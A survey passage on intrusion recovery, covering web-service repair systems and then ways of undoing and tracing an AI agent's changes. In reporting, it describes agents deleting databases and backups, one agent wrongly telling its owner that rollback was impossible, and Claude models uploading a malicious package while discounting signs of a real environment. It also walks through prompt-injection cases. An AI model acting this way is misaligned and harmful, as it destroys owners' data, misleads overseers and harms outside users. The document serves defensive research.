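| Shuttle | the provider adds recording to the database library and servers | must get random numbers and the time from Shuttle, so that a replay repeats them | none | chooses a snapshot, and lists the malicious requests for a selective replay |
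| Rectify | all requests and statements pass through its proxies | needs regular web addresses | one request of every kind | identifies the malicious requests |
| Sanare | as for Rectify, plus access to files and outgoing calls | no special structure | as for Rectify, repeated when an update changes what requests do | as for Rectify, plus a compensating action for each outside service |

The claim that Shuttle requires no code changes is doubtful, because an existing application would need editing if it reads the clock directly or if its owner wants Shuttle to notify users about changed results.

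The other two require work from the administrator instead of the programmer. Sanare's training needs a separate copy of the application with dummy versions of its outside services, so that test requests don't make real payments. If a request has different effects for different kinds of user, the administrator must supply an example of each. Sanare cannot undo a kind of request that was missing from the training. An administrator who doesn't know the application well could easily overlook a kind of request, and might not find out until a repair failed.

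### Applications made of many small services

Large web applications often consist of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. One click may set off a chain of calls, each changing a different database. *µVerum* (Matos, Pardal and colleagues, 2023) is designed for such applications, but it requires changes to their code. Routers attach a number to each user's request, and the log records every call that results from it. Developers write a compensating action for each operation that may need undoing, which took 6 to 30 lines of code in the tests.

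When the administrator selects a malicious request, µVerum follows the chain of calls and runs the compensating action for each call. Developers can require some of these actions to run in a certain order, or a group of them to succeed or fail together. They can also block an operation during the repair, for instance so that nobody buys an item at a price the attacker has changed. µVerum reduced performance by less than 14% and undid an intrusion in about a second.

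Developers know what their own operations mean, so they can write a better undo than a program could infer from logs, but they have to write one for every operation and keep it up to date. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), which deals with failures rather than intrusions, requires a similar effort. It divides the actions used to repair microservices into those that the system can safely repeat, those with an automatic inverse, those that need a specially written compensating action, and those that can't be undone, which it doesn't allow by default.

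## Repair across several machines and services

µVerum can follow an intrusion from one service to the next because a single company runs them all. Attacks also spread between companies that keep separate records. Suppose the small firm's server had sent Alice's order, with the false price of paper, to an online billing company. Repairing the firm's server puts the price back to 10, but the billing company still has an invoice for 40. The firm has to supply the corrected figure, because nothing in the billing company's own logs looks wrong. The billing company must also decide whether the firm has the right to change a past invoice.

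Doing this kind of repair by hand is slow, even within one organisation. In January 2011, attackers broke into several machines at SourceForge, a site that hosted over 300,000 software projects. According to Kim and colleagues, the whole team spent five days locking down the servers, resetting two million passwords that the attackers might have captured, comparing the projects' files with a backup from before the attack, and reinstalling the servers.

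### Dare: joining the histories of several machines

Kim and colleagues built Dare (2012) to extend Retro's selective re-execution to a group of machines. Each machine records its own action history. Dare links these histories by giving every network connection a random token, which the machines at both ends record. Addresses and port numbers would not identify a connection reliably, because computers reuse port numbers.

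The researchers illustrate the repair with a simplified version of the SourceForge attack. An intruder uses a stolen account to log in to an internet-facing gateway machine, and from there to an internal machine.

1. The administrator identifies the intruder's login on the gateway. The gateway's repair controller, the program that runs the repair, removes that login, so the connection to the internal machine should never have happened.
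2. The gateway's controller sends a `rollback` message with the connection's token to the controller on the internal machine.
3. The internal machine returns its record of the connection to the starting point and begins redoing the actions that used it.
4. The gateway removes its side of the connection and sends a `done` message. The internal machine then undoes the intruder's session and everything that followed from it.

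If a legitimate connection needs to be re-run, the two machines can re-run it together. Retro needed a person's help in such cases because it controlled only one end of the connection.

Dare avoids involving the other machine if it can. If a program sends the same bytes during the repair as it did originally, for example to request a website's address, Dare gives it the recorded reply. This would probably not work for encrypted connections, because their keys change.

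Long-running servers are another problem, because Dare, like Retro, has to restart them from the beginning. Regularly saving the server's state would let repair start from a later point, but each copy took 0.6 seconds and 4 MB in the researchers' example. Dare instead lets the server's developer mark quiet points, when the server has finished one request and is waiting for the next. A server in that state is equivalent to one that has just started, so repair can begin at the last quiet point before the attack.

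Dare must normally still repeat everything the server did afterwards, because an intruder who had taken over the server could have falsified the later marks. If a server hands each connection to a separate process and never reads network data itself, its developers can declare the marks trustworthy. Dare can then skip repeating the server's work after the next quiet point.

Kim and colleagues tested this on two machines, with five legitimate logins before the intruder's and five after it. Without the marks, Dare restarted the login server and re-ran all ten legitimate logins, which took 3.7 seconds. With the marks, it repeated only the five later sessions' writes to a shared log file, which took 0.44 seconds. The test had only 8,953 objects and actions across both histories, so it gives little idea of how long repair would take on a large network.

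Dare cannot trace the later use of a stolen password, and it cannot add a connection that should have happened but didn't. Users cannot use a machine during its repair, although this helps to contain the attack. The controllers authenticate their messages with one shared secret key, so all the machines must belong to the same organisation. An intruder who stole the key could order repairs on any of them.

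### Aire: sending corrections to other organisations

Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich (2013) describe Aire in *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services*. Aire needs neither a shared key nor a central coordinator. They argue that no single party could direct the repair, because web services belong to different organisations that do not fully trust one another.

Each service runs its own copy of Aire, which logs the requests and responses that the service exchanges with others. It repairs the service's database much as Warp does. If the repair changes something that the service had sent elsewhere, Aire sends one of four repair messages:

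| Message | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| `replace` | Treat this past request as if it had contained the following data |
| `delete` | Treat this past request as if it had never arrived |
| `create` | Run this new request at a particular point in the past |
| `replace_response` | Replace the answer you received with this one |

Aire gives every request and response an identifier so that a later message can specify which one to correct. Different services have no common clock, so a `create` message contains a new request and the identifiers of the two earlier requests it should run between.

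Correcting an answer is awkward because a service doesn't normally contact its clients, the programs that send it requests. Each client therefore supplies an address where the service can send a short code. The client then uses the code to collect the correction from the service, so it can check the service's identity in the usual way.

### One attack through three services

Chandra and colleagues knew of no serious attack that had spread between web services in this way, so they staged four. One was based on a recent flaw in Facebook's version of OAuth, a protocol that lets people use an account on one site to sign in to another. It involved an OAuth login service, a question-and-answer site called Askbot, and Dpaste, a site for sharing pieces of code.

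The attack began when the login service's administrator mistakenly turned on a testing option that made every check of an e-mail address succeed. The attacker signed up to Askbot as somebody else, and the login service wrongly confirmed the victim's address. The attacker then posted a question containing code, which Askbot automatically copied to Dpaste. Another user downloaded the code, and Askbot included the question in its daily e-mail summary.

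To start the repair, the administrator deleted the request that had turned on the option. The repair then spread along the same path as the attack:

1. The login service turned the option off and re-ran the address check, which failed. It sent Askbot a `replace_response` message with the new result.
2. Askbot re-ran the attacker's sign-up and question, and both now failed. It also re-ran other users' requests that had depended on the question, and sent Dpaste a `delete` message for the code.
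3. Dpaste removed the code and notified the user who had downloaded it.

Askbot could not recall the daily e-mail, so as a compensating action it sent its administrator a corrected version.

| | Login service | Askbot | Dpaste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests repaired | 2 of 9 | 105 of 2,196 | 1 of 496 |
| Repair time | 0.10 s | 84.06 s | 3.91 s |

Askbot had 100 legitimate users, who each posted five questions and viewed the list of questions after the attacker had posted. Aire had to rebuild each of those lists without the attacker's question. It repaired only about 5% of Askbot's requests, but this took nearly half of the original run's 178 seconds because re-running a request was about ten times slower than running it normally. The researchers attribute this to slow communication between two parts of their prototype.

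Aire could not send the corrected lists to the people who had seen the false question, because its prototype does not support browsers. Someone who had followed the attacker's advice would not be notified unless they had also downloaded the code.

Recording reduced Askbot's throughput by 19% when users read questions and by 30% when they posted them. It added 5.5 to 9.2 KB of logs and saved data per request, or roughly 8 to 12 GB a day on a fully loaded server. At 12 GB a day, a 3 TB disk would fill in about eight months, although Chandra and colleagues write that it would hold a year of data at that rate. Eight months is still twice Mandiant's median for espionage.

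Each service chooses how long to keep its logs. If a service receives a repair message about a request that its logs no longer cover, the repair stops there. A service that keeps its logs for only a short time can therefore leave damage in place at all the services that received data from it.

### Repairing while another service is offline

If every service had to be available before a repair could begin, one broken server could delay the repair of all the others. An attacker could block the recovery by involving their own server and keeping it offline.

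Aire therefore repairs each service separately and queues messages for unavailable services. If a re-run program needs an answer from another service, Aire returns a provisional timeout error, which web programs already have to handle. When the real answer arrives, Aire repairs whatever depended on the timeout. Each repair affects only later requests, so the process eventually ends if every service accepts its messages and re-running a request gives consistent results.

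The researchers repeated the Askbot test with Dpaste offline. The login service and Askbot still completed their repairs, which closed the security hole immediately. When Dpaste came back online, it deleted the code. In another run, Dpaste never returned, and Aire notified Askbot's administrator that someone would have to deal with the code by hand.

Until all the repairs finish, clients may see a mixture of old and corrected data. Suppose the firm keeps its price list with an online storage service. A shop's program reads the intruder's price of 1 at noon. The storage service repairs the list at one o'clock. At two o'clock the program reads a price of 10, before it has received the correction to its noon reading. The program can handle this because it would read the same two prices if a colleague had changed the price back.

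Chandra and colleagues give developers a general rule that a repair should look to clients as if another user had made ordinary changes in the present. Programs that already allow for several simultaneous users then need little or no change.

Repair can conflict with a service's guarantees. If a storage service guarantees that old versions never disappear, Aire cannot remove the intruder's version from the list. The service instead keeps the old history and starts a second branch with the corrected versions, as in the version-control program Git. Adding such branches to a spreadsheet program took 44 lines of code. Five of the ten popular web services that the researchers examined kept version histories, and any of those five without branches would need a similar change.

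A lock service, which ensures that only one program at a time can use a resource, is harder to repair. During a repair, it might give the lock to a different program before the original holder has been notified. Chandra and colleagues think that web services rarely depend on each other so closely, but a booking site might have the same problem. If an intruder cancelled Alice's seat and Bob then bought it, restoring her booking would leave them both with confirmations until Bob received a correction.

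### Deciding who may rewrite the past

A repair interface gives attackers a new target. If anyone who knew a request's identifier could change that request, an attacker who broke into one service could collect thousands of identifiers and rewrite past requests at many other services.

In Aire, the developers of each service write a function that determines whether the service accepts a repair message. The function receives the original request and the proposed replacement, and can query the database as it was at the time of the original request. In the tests, this function accepted a repair only on behalf of the user who had made the original request, and took 55 lines of code.

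Under this rule, an attacker with Alice's password could still delete requests she made months ago and have Aire spread the consequences to other companies. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a service could require stronger proof of identity for a repair than for an ordinary request. None of their tests included a malicious repair message.

A service may also have good reasons to refuse a genuine repair. Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, in slides for a talk on Aire, ask whether the sender of an e-mail should be able to delete it from the recipients' mailboxes. They suggest that a service could ask its administrator to confirm a repair. The firm's billing company might refuse to alter an invoice that the customer had already received, and issue a credit note instead.

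Some rejections are temporary. In another test, a spreadsheet service rejected repairs because the permission a user had given the sending service had expired. Aire kept the repair messages and showed them to the user at the next login. Once the user renewed the permission, the repair succeeded. If a service keeps rejecting repairs or does not run Aire at all, the damage remains there, and someone has to persuade its administrator to fix it by hand.

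### Polygraph: removing corrupted copies

Programs that synchronise data between devices spread damage automatically. If a thief changes a contact on a stolen phone, the other devices copy the change and discard the correct version. *Effective and Efficient Compromise Recovery for Weakly Consistent Replication* (Kotla, Marshall and colleagues, 2009) describes Polygraph, which removes the false versions and restores good ones that the false versions had replaced.

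One device acts as an archive and logs every version it receives. Each version also carries a taint vector, a list of the latest version from each device that influenced it. The slides by Mahajan, Kotla and colleagues explain how Polygraph uses this list once someone reports that a device, B, was compromised at a certain time. It keeps a version *v* if B did not influence it, or if

latest(B, *v*) ≤ cut(B)

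Here latest(B, *v*) is the number of the latest version from B that influenced *v*, and cut(B) is the number of the latest version from B that reached the archive before the compromise. Checking only the latest version that influenced *v* is enough, because if it is safe, any earlier influence from B must be safe too.

Suppose a thief takes Carol's phone on Tuesday, and the archive already has everything she entered on Monday.

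| Contact | What happened | After recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier | Carol corrected it on her phone on Monday, and her laptop added an address on Wednesday | kept, with the address |
| Customer | Her laptop added it on Wednesday, and the thief changed it on Thursday | Wednesday's version |
| False bank contact | The thief created it on Thursday, and a colleague added a note on Friday | removed, along with the note |

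If Carol's correction had not reached the archive before the theft, Polygraph would treat it as suspect, which would be a false positive.

Restoring a backup would also mean copying the data to all the devices again. Polygraph leaves good versions where they are, which saves network traffic. It also keeps later changes that did not depend on the compromised device, so Chandra and colleagues are too harsh when they object that it does not try to preserve legitimate actions. But like Taser, it loses legitimate work based on corrupted data, such as the colleague's note.

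Polygraph's approach also makes it easier to decide who may order a repair. *Weakly-consistent Distributed Collection Compromised Replica Recovery* (Rodeheffer, Wobber and colleagues, 2008), a patent application for a closely related design, lets one collection manager admit devices, cancel a stolen device's key and tell the other devices to delete tainted versions. This suits one person's devices or a single company, but the firm and its billing company would first have to agree on a manager that could delete data from both.

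## Undoing an AI agent's changes in systems it shares with people

An AI agent's language model receives a request and chooses a tool call, such as a database query or a command. The software around the model, called a harness, runs the call and returns the result. The model then chooses the next call, and this repeats until it treats the task as finished. When an agent works in a company's database or cloud account, its mistakes spread through the same files, rows and services as an intruder's changes would, and people make further changes on top of them.

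An intruder's actions are all unwanted, so recovery can cancel all of them. An agent may make twenty changes in a session and get one wrong, and its owner wants to cancel only that one. On the other hand, the agent's calls pass through a harness, which can record each call, much as the e-mail server's proxy recorded verbs, and save the information needed to reverse it.

Designers of agent software use "undo" and "rollback" for two different operations. Rewinding returns a system to an earlier state and discards all later changes, whoever made them. Selective undo removes the agent's changes, ideally just the mistaken ones, and keeps the rest.

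### A lamp priced at 4 instead of 40

Suppose the small firm has opened a web shop and lets an agent maintain the price list.

1. 10:00: the agent changes the price of a desk lamp from 40 to 4 by mistake.
2. 10:20: a customer orders three lamps. The shop creates an invoice for 12 and e-mails it.
3. 10:40: Carol adds a delivery of 20 lamps to the stock count.
4. 11:00: Bob notices the price.

| Repair | Price | Customer's order | Carol's stock update | Invoice in the shop's records |
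| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restore a snapshot from 09:59 | 40 | lost | lost | lost |
| Reverse only the price change | 40 | kept | kept | 12 |
| Reverse the price change and re-run the order | 40 | kept | kept | 120 |

Restoring the snapshot is the worst choice because the customer has an invoice for an order that the shop no longer has a record of, and there are 20 lamps on the shelf that the database doesn't count. Reversing the price change keeps everyone's work but leaves an invoice based on the wrong price.

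Re-running the order gives the arithmetically correct total, but the shop has already quoted the customer 12. At the correct price of 40, the customer might have bought one lamp or none. This is a replay conflict, and the e-mailed invoice is an external effect, so Bob has to decide whether to honour the price or write to the customer. A recovery system could help him most by correcting the price, leaving the order alone and giving him a list of orders placed while the price was wrong.

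To produce that list, the system needs a record of the dependency between the agent's change and the customer's order. The agent's log does not contain this because the customer ordered through the shop's website, not the agent's tools. The shop's database or web application would have to record the dependency, as Warp does.

### Preparing the undo before the change

The best time to prepare an undo is before the change, while the old value still exists. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides every tool that changes something into three parts. Prepare saves whatever the undo will need, execute makes the change, and reverse is a script that restores the earlier state. For the lamp, prepare would save the 40, execute would write the 4, and reverse would write the 40 back. If the tool deletes a database, prepare first copies its tables and rows, because nothing could reconstruct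 them afterwards.

CoAgent is designed mainly to let several agents work on one system at the same time. It ranks the agents at the start and aims for the result they would have produced by working one after another in that order. If an earlier-ranked agent's write arrives late, CoAgent reverses the writes that later-ranked agents have already made to the same object, applies the late write, and then reapplies the others. It can therefore change the middle of a sequence without discarding the later writes.

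Sometimes an agent acts on a value that another agent then changes. Retro would find the affected work by comparing a program's old and new inputs, but CoAgent notifies the agent and lets the model decide what to do. In one test on a live group of servers, one agent was replacing a faulty version of a program while a second was setting up a trial copy of it. The second agent had read the faulty version number before the first corrected it. After the notice, the second agent changed that one setting on the trial copy and kept the rest of its work. This took 6.4 seconds, compared with about 29 seconds for a method that cancelled the agent's task and restarted it.

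The model's judgement is a new source of error. In five of 100 trials, the notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered to its task, an error that could leave the effect of a wrong value in place. Lyu and colleagues used a cheap model and expect stronger models to do better.

Some tool calls cannot be reversed, such as sending mail outside the organisation or making a payment. CoAgent does not run these until every earlier-ranked agent has finished, so that a late change cannot invalidate them. This prevents conflicts between agents, but it would not stop a single agent from sending a customer the wrong price once its turn came.

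CoAgent also deletes the saved undo data when an agent's session commits, so it can't undo the session's changes after that. If the pricing agent's session had committed by 10:05, Bob would be nearly an hour too late to use CoAgent to undo its changes. CoAgent also tracks only the calls that pass through its own tools. If Carol had noticed the price at 10:45 and changed it to 42 on the shop's website, CoAgent would have no record of her correction, and a simple reverse script would overwrite it with 40. A safer script would first check that the price was still 4.

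### Reversing everything since a checkpoint

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores an agent's environment, including remote services, to an earlier state. The agent's own files and programs are kept in a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer, and Planarian saves checkpoints of the sandbox between tool calls. It cannot checkpoint a database that somebody else runs, so it puts a proxy between the agent and the database. For each change, the proxy saves the data that will be affected, makes the change, and records which rows were affected, all in one transaction. The proxy rejects requests it could not reverse.

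To roll back, Planarian reverses the agent's database changes, newest first, and restores the sandbox. It does not rewind the model's context (the text of the session so far), so the agent still has a record of what it tried. Planarian added 3% to the total time on 50 database tasks, with a checkpoint after every request.

Returning to a checkpoint removes everything the agent did after it, so it is not selective undo. If the lamp was the third of twenty price changes, returning to the point just before it would also remove the seventeen changes that followed. Guo and colleagues designed Planarian partly so that an agent could start again from an earlier point after an approach failed, and in that case the later steps should be removed.

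A rollback would leave the customer's order in place, because the order never passed through the proxy. Carol's stock update might not be so lucky. Suppose the shop keeps the price and the stock count in one database row, and the proxy saved the whole row:

| | Price | Stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row saved by the proxy at 10:00 | 40 | 10 |
| After the agent's change | 4 | 10 |
| After the customer's order | 4 | 7 |
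| After Carol's delivery | 4 | 27 |
| After restoring the saved row | 40 | 10 |
| What the firm wants | 40 | 27 |

Guo and colleagues guarantee consistency only if nobody else affects the data that the agent can read or change. This condition is reasonable for an agent with its own database, but the shop's database doesn't meet it.

### Holding changes back until someone has checked them

A system can avoid much of this repair by delaying the agent's changes. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. The agent edits and reads a private copy of the files, called shadow state, while everyone else sees the originals. Cordon holds messages, network requests and other outward actions in an outbox. When the task ends, Cordon checks it as a whole, then either applies the file changes and releases the held actions, or discards both.

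Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. In the researchers' example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to a channel of colleagues. Each step is normal, but together they could send the key to everyone in the channel. Cordon records that the summary came from the log and the message from the summary, so it can stop the message even if the text no longer contains the key.

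Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the tasks around five kinds of risk that Cordon's checks cover, so the result is little evidence of how well it handles other kinds of mistakes. When a person approved every held action, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

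Discarding held changes is fast and complete. In tests that repeated five scripted failures three times each, Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and work could continue normally afterwards in all 15 runs. Git's `restore` command, which many developers use for this purpose, left a median of 73 differences behind because it ignores files that Git was not already tracking, and work could not continue in any of its 15 runs.

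If Cordon held the lamp's new price, no customer would see it, so there would be no order to fix. But a check would have to catch the mistake. Setting the price to 4 doesn't reveal a secret or touch a protected file, so someone would have to write a rule for it, such as holding any price cut of more than half for approval. Once Cordon has released a change to an outside service, it can only keep a record for an audit or a compensating action. It also can't hold back actions by plugins whose effects it can't observe.

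Holding every change would slow an agent down, so it helps to know which ones to hold. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) grades each proposed call before it runs, using a list of each tool's effects that a person wrote in advance. An irreversible call gets 0, a call with an exact inverse gets 1, and partly compensable calls fall in between. A series of calls gets the grade of its lowest-graded call, and POLAR rejects anything below 0.8.

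This can stop useful work. On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213 under POLAR, although scores rose for four of the six models on airline tasks. The lamp example shows another problem with grading calls one at a time. A list of this kind would probably grade a price change as reversible because the old price can be restored, but the change is no longer fully reversible once a customer has ordered.

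### Undoing one command among many

Tools for programmers mostly deal with files, which are easier to restore than a shared database. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that logs file changes so they can be rolled back. Such a log could restore a program file that the agent had damaged, but not a price in the shop's database.

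*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective way to restore files. It is a design for a command shell in which the user types a request in ordinary language and a model writes the code to carry it out. For each request, NaSh would save the old version of every file the code changes. The new versions would take effect immediately, so other programs could use them. The user could later undo one request without undoing later ones, or restore only some of the files it changed. NaSh would keep the old versions until space ran short, along with a record of which request had replaced each one.

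Undoing a request from the middle of a sequence can create conflicts. If a later request changed the same file, NaSh would detect the conflict from the file's version number and ask the user what to do. Conflicts between different files are harder to find. For example, one request might install a software package and a later one might install a second package that depends on the first. Undoing only the first request breaks the second package, even if the two requests changed no files in common. Gyawali and colleagues say that detecting such cases would require extensive tracing, including of every file read, which is the kind of record Retro keeps.

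NaSh would block calls to outside services unless the user allowed them. For the longer term, its designers propose that services supply their own undo. For each operation, a service would offer an "undo stub", an operation that reverses it. Every response would include an "undo context" with the information needed to request the undo and any limits on it, such as a deadline. If one service called others, it would normally pass on the earliest deadline. For example, if a warehouse could cancel a delivery until 17:00 and a payment company could refund the money for 30 days, a shop using both would report that the order could be undone until 17:00.

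With a deadline like this, the agent's owner would know how quickly to check its work. None of the other designs gives the owner this information. Some services might reverse an action but keep the payment, and others might offer no undo at all. Like µVerum, the proposal needs developers to write an undo for every operation, but these developers would be spread across many companies. Gyawali and colleagues describe the design but report no tests of it.

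| | What it can undo | Can it undo one change and keep the agent's later ones? | When the chance ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoAgent | calls to tools with a reverse part | yes | when the agent's session commits |
| Planarian | the sandbox and supported database requests | no | when the checkpoint or undo log is gone |
| Cordon | changes it is still holding | no, it discards the task's changes together | when it applies or releases them |
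| NaSh (design only) | file changes, request by request | yes | when the user or the system deletes the old versions |

### Testing selective undo

CoAgent can have a second agent write new tools during a job, along with code to undo each tool's changes. In a run of 71 tasks, this agent wrote 12 tools that changed something and found a working undo for each. But an undo that works once may fail when the system starts from a different state. For example, if an agent changes a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, an undo that always writes 30 is wrong on a machine where the limit was 45 or had not been set.

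Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, tested undo programs for agents that modify their own harness, such as by adding tools or changing settings. They gave a model 600 tasks and had it write both the change and a program to undo it. The change did what the task required in 478 cases, but in 197 of those (41%) the undo program failed when the researchers tried it from a range of starting states. After they gave the model a richer set of undo commands and up to four more attempts, it produced a working undo for 180 of the 197.

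Another test in the same paper measured selective undo directly, on 300 new tasks:

1. The agent made a first change to its harness.
2. A second, legitimate change followed.
3. The recovery method tried to undo only the first change.

To succeed, it had to remove the first change completely, keep the second and alter nothing else. In one version of the test, the two changes affected different parts of the harness, such as a setting and a tool. In the other, they affected different items in the same part, such as two entries in one list.

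The researchers compared three methods. A full snapshot saved the entire harness before the first change. An effect-scoped snapshot saved only the values that the first change touched. The third was the undo program the model had written with EvoUndo.

| Method | Success, different parts | Success, same part | Average storage | Average time to undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 1,165 bytes | 0.084 ms |
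| Effect-scoped snapshot | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 (53%) | 178 bytes | 0.039 ms |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 (81%) | 131 of 300 (44%) | 394 bytes | 0.050 ms |

The full snapshot always failed because restoring it erased the second change. That result follows from the test's design, but Carol's stock update is lost in the same way when the firm restores its database from 09:59.

The drop in the third column matters more for shared systems. When both changes affected the same part, even the better method failed almost half the time. For example, a saved copy of a list doesn't contain an item that somebody added later, so restoring the copy deletes that item. The lamp's database row has the same problem, which a method that saved and restored only the price would avoid.

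EvoUndo never succeeded where the effect-scoped snapshot failed, so having a model write the undo gave no advantage in this test. Sah and colleagues suggest that model-written undo programs might help where nobody can simply save and restore the old value, but they did not show this. Their harness was also a simulation, with no outside services and no people making changes at the same time.

### What a database can recover after an agent's mistake

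All these methods work only if somebody installs them before the mistake. Most agents today work directly on ordinary databases, which cannot roll back a transaction after it commits. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured how much these databases could recover.

In three real cases, an AI agent deleted a database, and the data was recovered from a copy the agent could not reach. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted an application's live database and told the owner that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's own rollback restored the data. In February 2026, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a database and its automatic snapshots. The data was restored a day later from a copy held by Amazon's support staff. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume that contained both the live database and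 its backups. The hosting company recovered the data from its own backups and has since added a delay before deletions take effect.

In the first part of the experiment, the researchers wrote scripts for 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table, updating too many rows or creating an unwanted administrator account. They ran the scripts on four common databases (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite) and tried to recover, once with only what each database keeps by default and once with the minimum backup its makers recommend.

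The minimum backup recovered every protected row that the mistakes had destroyed. However, on MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by mistake remained after the recovery because the backup did not cover accounts. If an intruder had created that account, they could still use it to get back in.

Restoring these backups also undoes changes other than the mistake. The PostgreSQL backup restores the whole database server, so the firm would still need a selective method, such as Phoenix's, to keep the customer's order and Carol's update.

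The second part tested agents based on six small language models on nine databases with no backup prepared. The agents received vague or risky instructions, such as freeing disk space or cleaning up test data. Under default settings, they permanently destroyed protected rows in 15% of trials on MySQL and on SQLite. They did so in none of the 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, because Cassandra saves a snapshot before anyone deletes or empties a table.

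The result for MySQL is probably too pessimistic. MySQL keeps a log of changes by default, but the researchers loaded their data with logging off and cleared the log before each trial. On a real server with a complete log, an administrator might recover more. The models were also much weaker than the best current ones, so the loss rates are a poor guide to what a leading model would do. The database's settings determine whether the data can be recovered, however good the model is.

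In 215 of the 392 trials with losses, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. This happened partly because one task told the agent to delete everything not on a list, and the list left out the copy. A person giving an agent a clean-up job could easily make the same omission. An agent with permission to delete backups can remove the means of recovery without malice, so storage protections designed against intruders are useful here too.

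An administrator also has to find out what the agent did. In at least a fifth of the damaging trials, the agent's report was missing or unusable, usually because the agent had used up its 15 turns before writing one. The administrator should therefore start recovery from the database's log or the harness's record of calls, and use the agent's report as a hint at most.

### Withdrawing a package from a public repository

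An agent's mistake can also affect people who have no connection with its owner. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined security tests in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, a bundle of program code for others to install, to a public software repository. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

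According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found its first three incidents by reviewing transcripts of past tests. A transcript is a form of action history that can show what an agent uploaded and when, but not who downloaded the package or what the code did on their computers.

Removing a package from a repository is a compensating action with a limited reach:

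| | Does removing the package fix it? |
| --- | --- |
| New downloads from the repository | yes |
| Copies on other download sites | only if those sites remove them too |
| Computers that have already installed it | no |
| Other software that includes its code | no, its developers must release a new version |
| Data or passwords that the code has sent out | no, though owners can change the passwords |

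The repository's download log can help with the third row, much as Dpaste could notify the user who had downloaded the attacker's code. But many public repositories allow anonymous downloads, so the log may contain only network addresses.

Holding the upload back would have been far more effective than withdrawing it. CoAgent could treat publishing as a call that can't be undone, and Cordon could keep the package in its outbox until someone reviewed it. Both work only if the agent has no other route to the internet, and the people running the test thought it had no route at all.

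For anyone who installed such a package, the damage is an ordinary intrusion, and the installation is the intrusion point. The agent's owner cannot repair that person's computer from the agent's log. The computer's administrator can undo the effects selectively only if the computer was already keeping an action history and the warning arrives within the recovery window.

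## Following an AI agent's error through its memory and later actions

Anyone reversing an agent's tool calls must first know which ones to reverse. A harness can log every call, but the log does not show why the model made each one. Anything in the model's context, including the results of earlier calls and its own earlier text, may influence what it does next.

### A malicious page at step 12

Suppose the small firm asks an agent to compare paper suppliers and draft an order, a task that takes 50 steps. At step 12 the agent opens a web page with a hidden instruction to leave Northgate, the cheapest supplier, out of any comparison. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material an agent will read. The agent obeys, and its draft order names a more expensive supplier.

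Because the page stays in the context, a cautious tool has to mark all 38 later steps. Alternatively, the harness could make the agent cite its sources and mark only the steps that cite the page. Suppose six steps cite it, but its errors affected nine. Marking those six would catch five of the affected steps and miss four, including one in which the agent asked every supplier except Northgate for a quote. It would also unnecessarily mark a step that used only the page's postage rates, which were correct.

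| What the tool marks | Steps marked | False positives | False negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything after step 12 | 38 | 29 | 0 |
| Steps that cite the page | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Taser's policies offer a similar choice. A more detailed log made that choice easier for files, but it helps much less for an AI agent. The harness already has every word the model received, and that record does not show which words influenced it.

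Searching later steps for text copied from the page could also miss the page's influence. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) point out in *Ghost in the Agent* that models rewrite what they read, and that an agent may store malicious text in memory and act on it days later. A page can also change which tool the model calls without any of its words appearing in the call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) gives the example of a page that is safe to summarise but dangerous if it determines who receives an e-mail.

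NeuroTaint, built by Cai and colleagues, compares texts by meaning instead of wording. If it finds no match, it tests whether the model would still make the call if the suspect text were removed or replaced with neutral text. On 400 scenarios the researchers put together, it scored 0.928 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed links and false ones. FIDES, which relies on labels and known routes between tools, scored 0.522. It can also flag harmless work that follows the same route as an attack, such as writing a report after reading a web page.

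### Finding the instruction that began an attack

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that works backwards from a suspicious call, much as BackTracker does from a suspicious file. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to download a program and upload it to GitHub. A hidden instruction on the download page makes the agent register an attacker's login key, read e-mail, verify the account and clear its working memory in between the legitimate steps. Some of these calls pass no data to one another, so a graph of data flows would not connect them.

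AgentTracer connects them in four steps:

1. It finds the suspicious call in the log and takes the section that starts with the user request before it.
2. A language model reads the agent's recorded reasoning to find which earlier result led to each call. AgentTracer keeps a link only if the log shows that the call succeeded.
3. It works out what the user's request allows, including supporting steps such as finding a file before sending it. It marks calls whose action, target or conditions fall outside that.
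4. It follows the marked links backwards. If they end at outside material, such as a web page, the log entry where that material came in is the injection point.

The researchers hid 600 recorded attacks among 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. AgentTracer identified the exact injection point in 94.17% of cases. It found 90.25% of the attackers' calls, and 93.56% of the calls it listed belonged to the attack.

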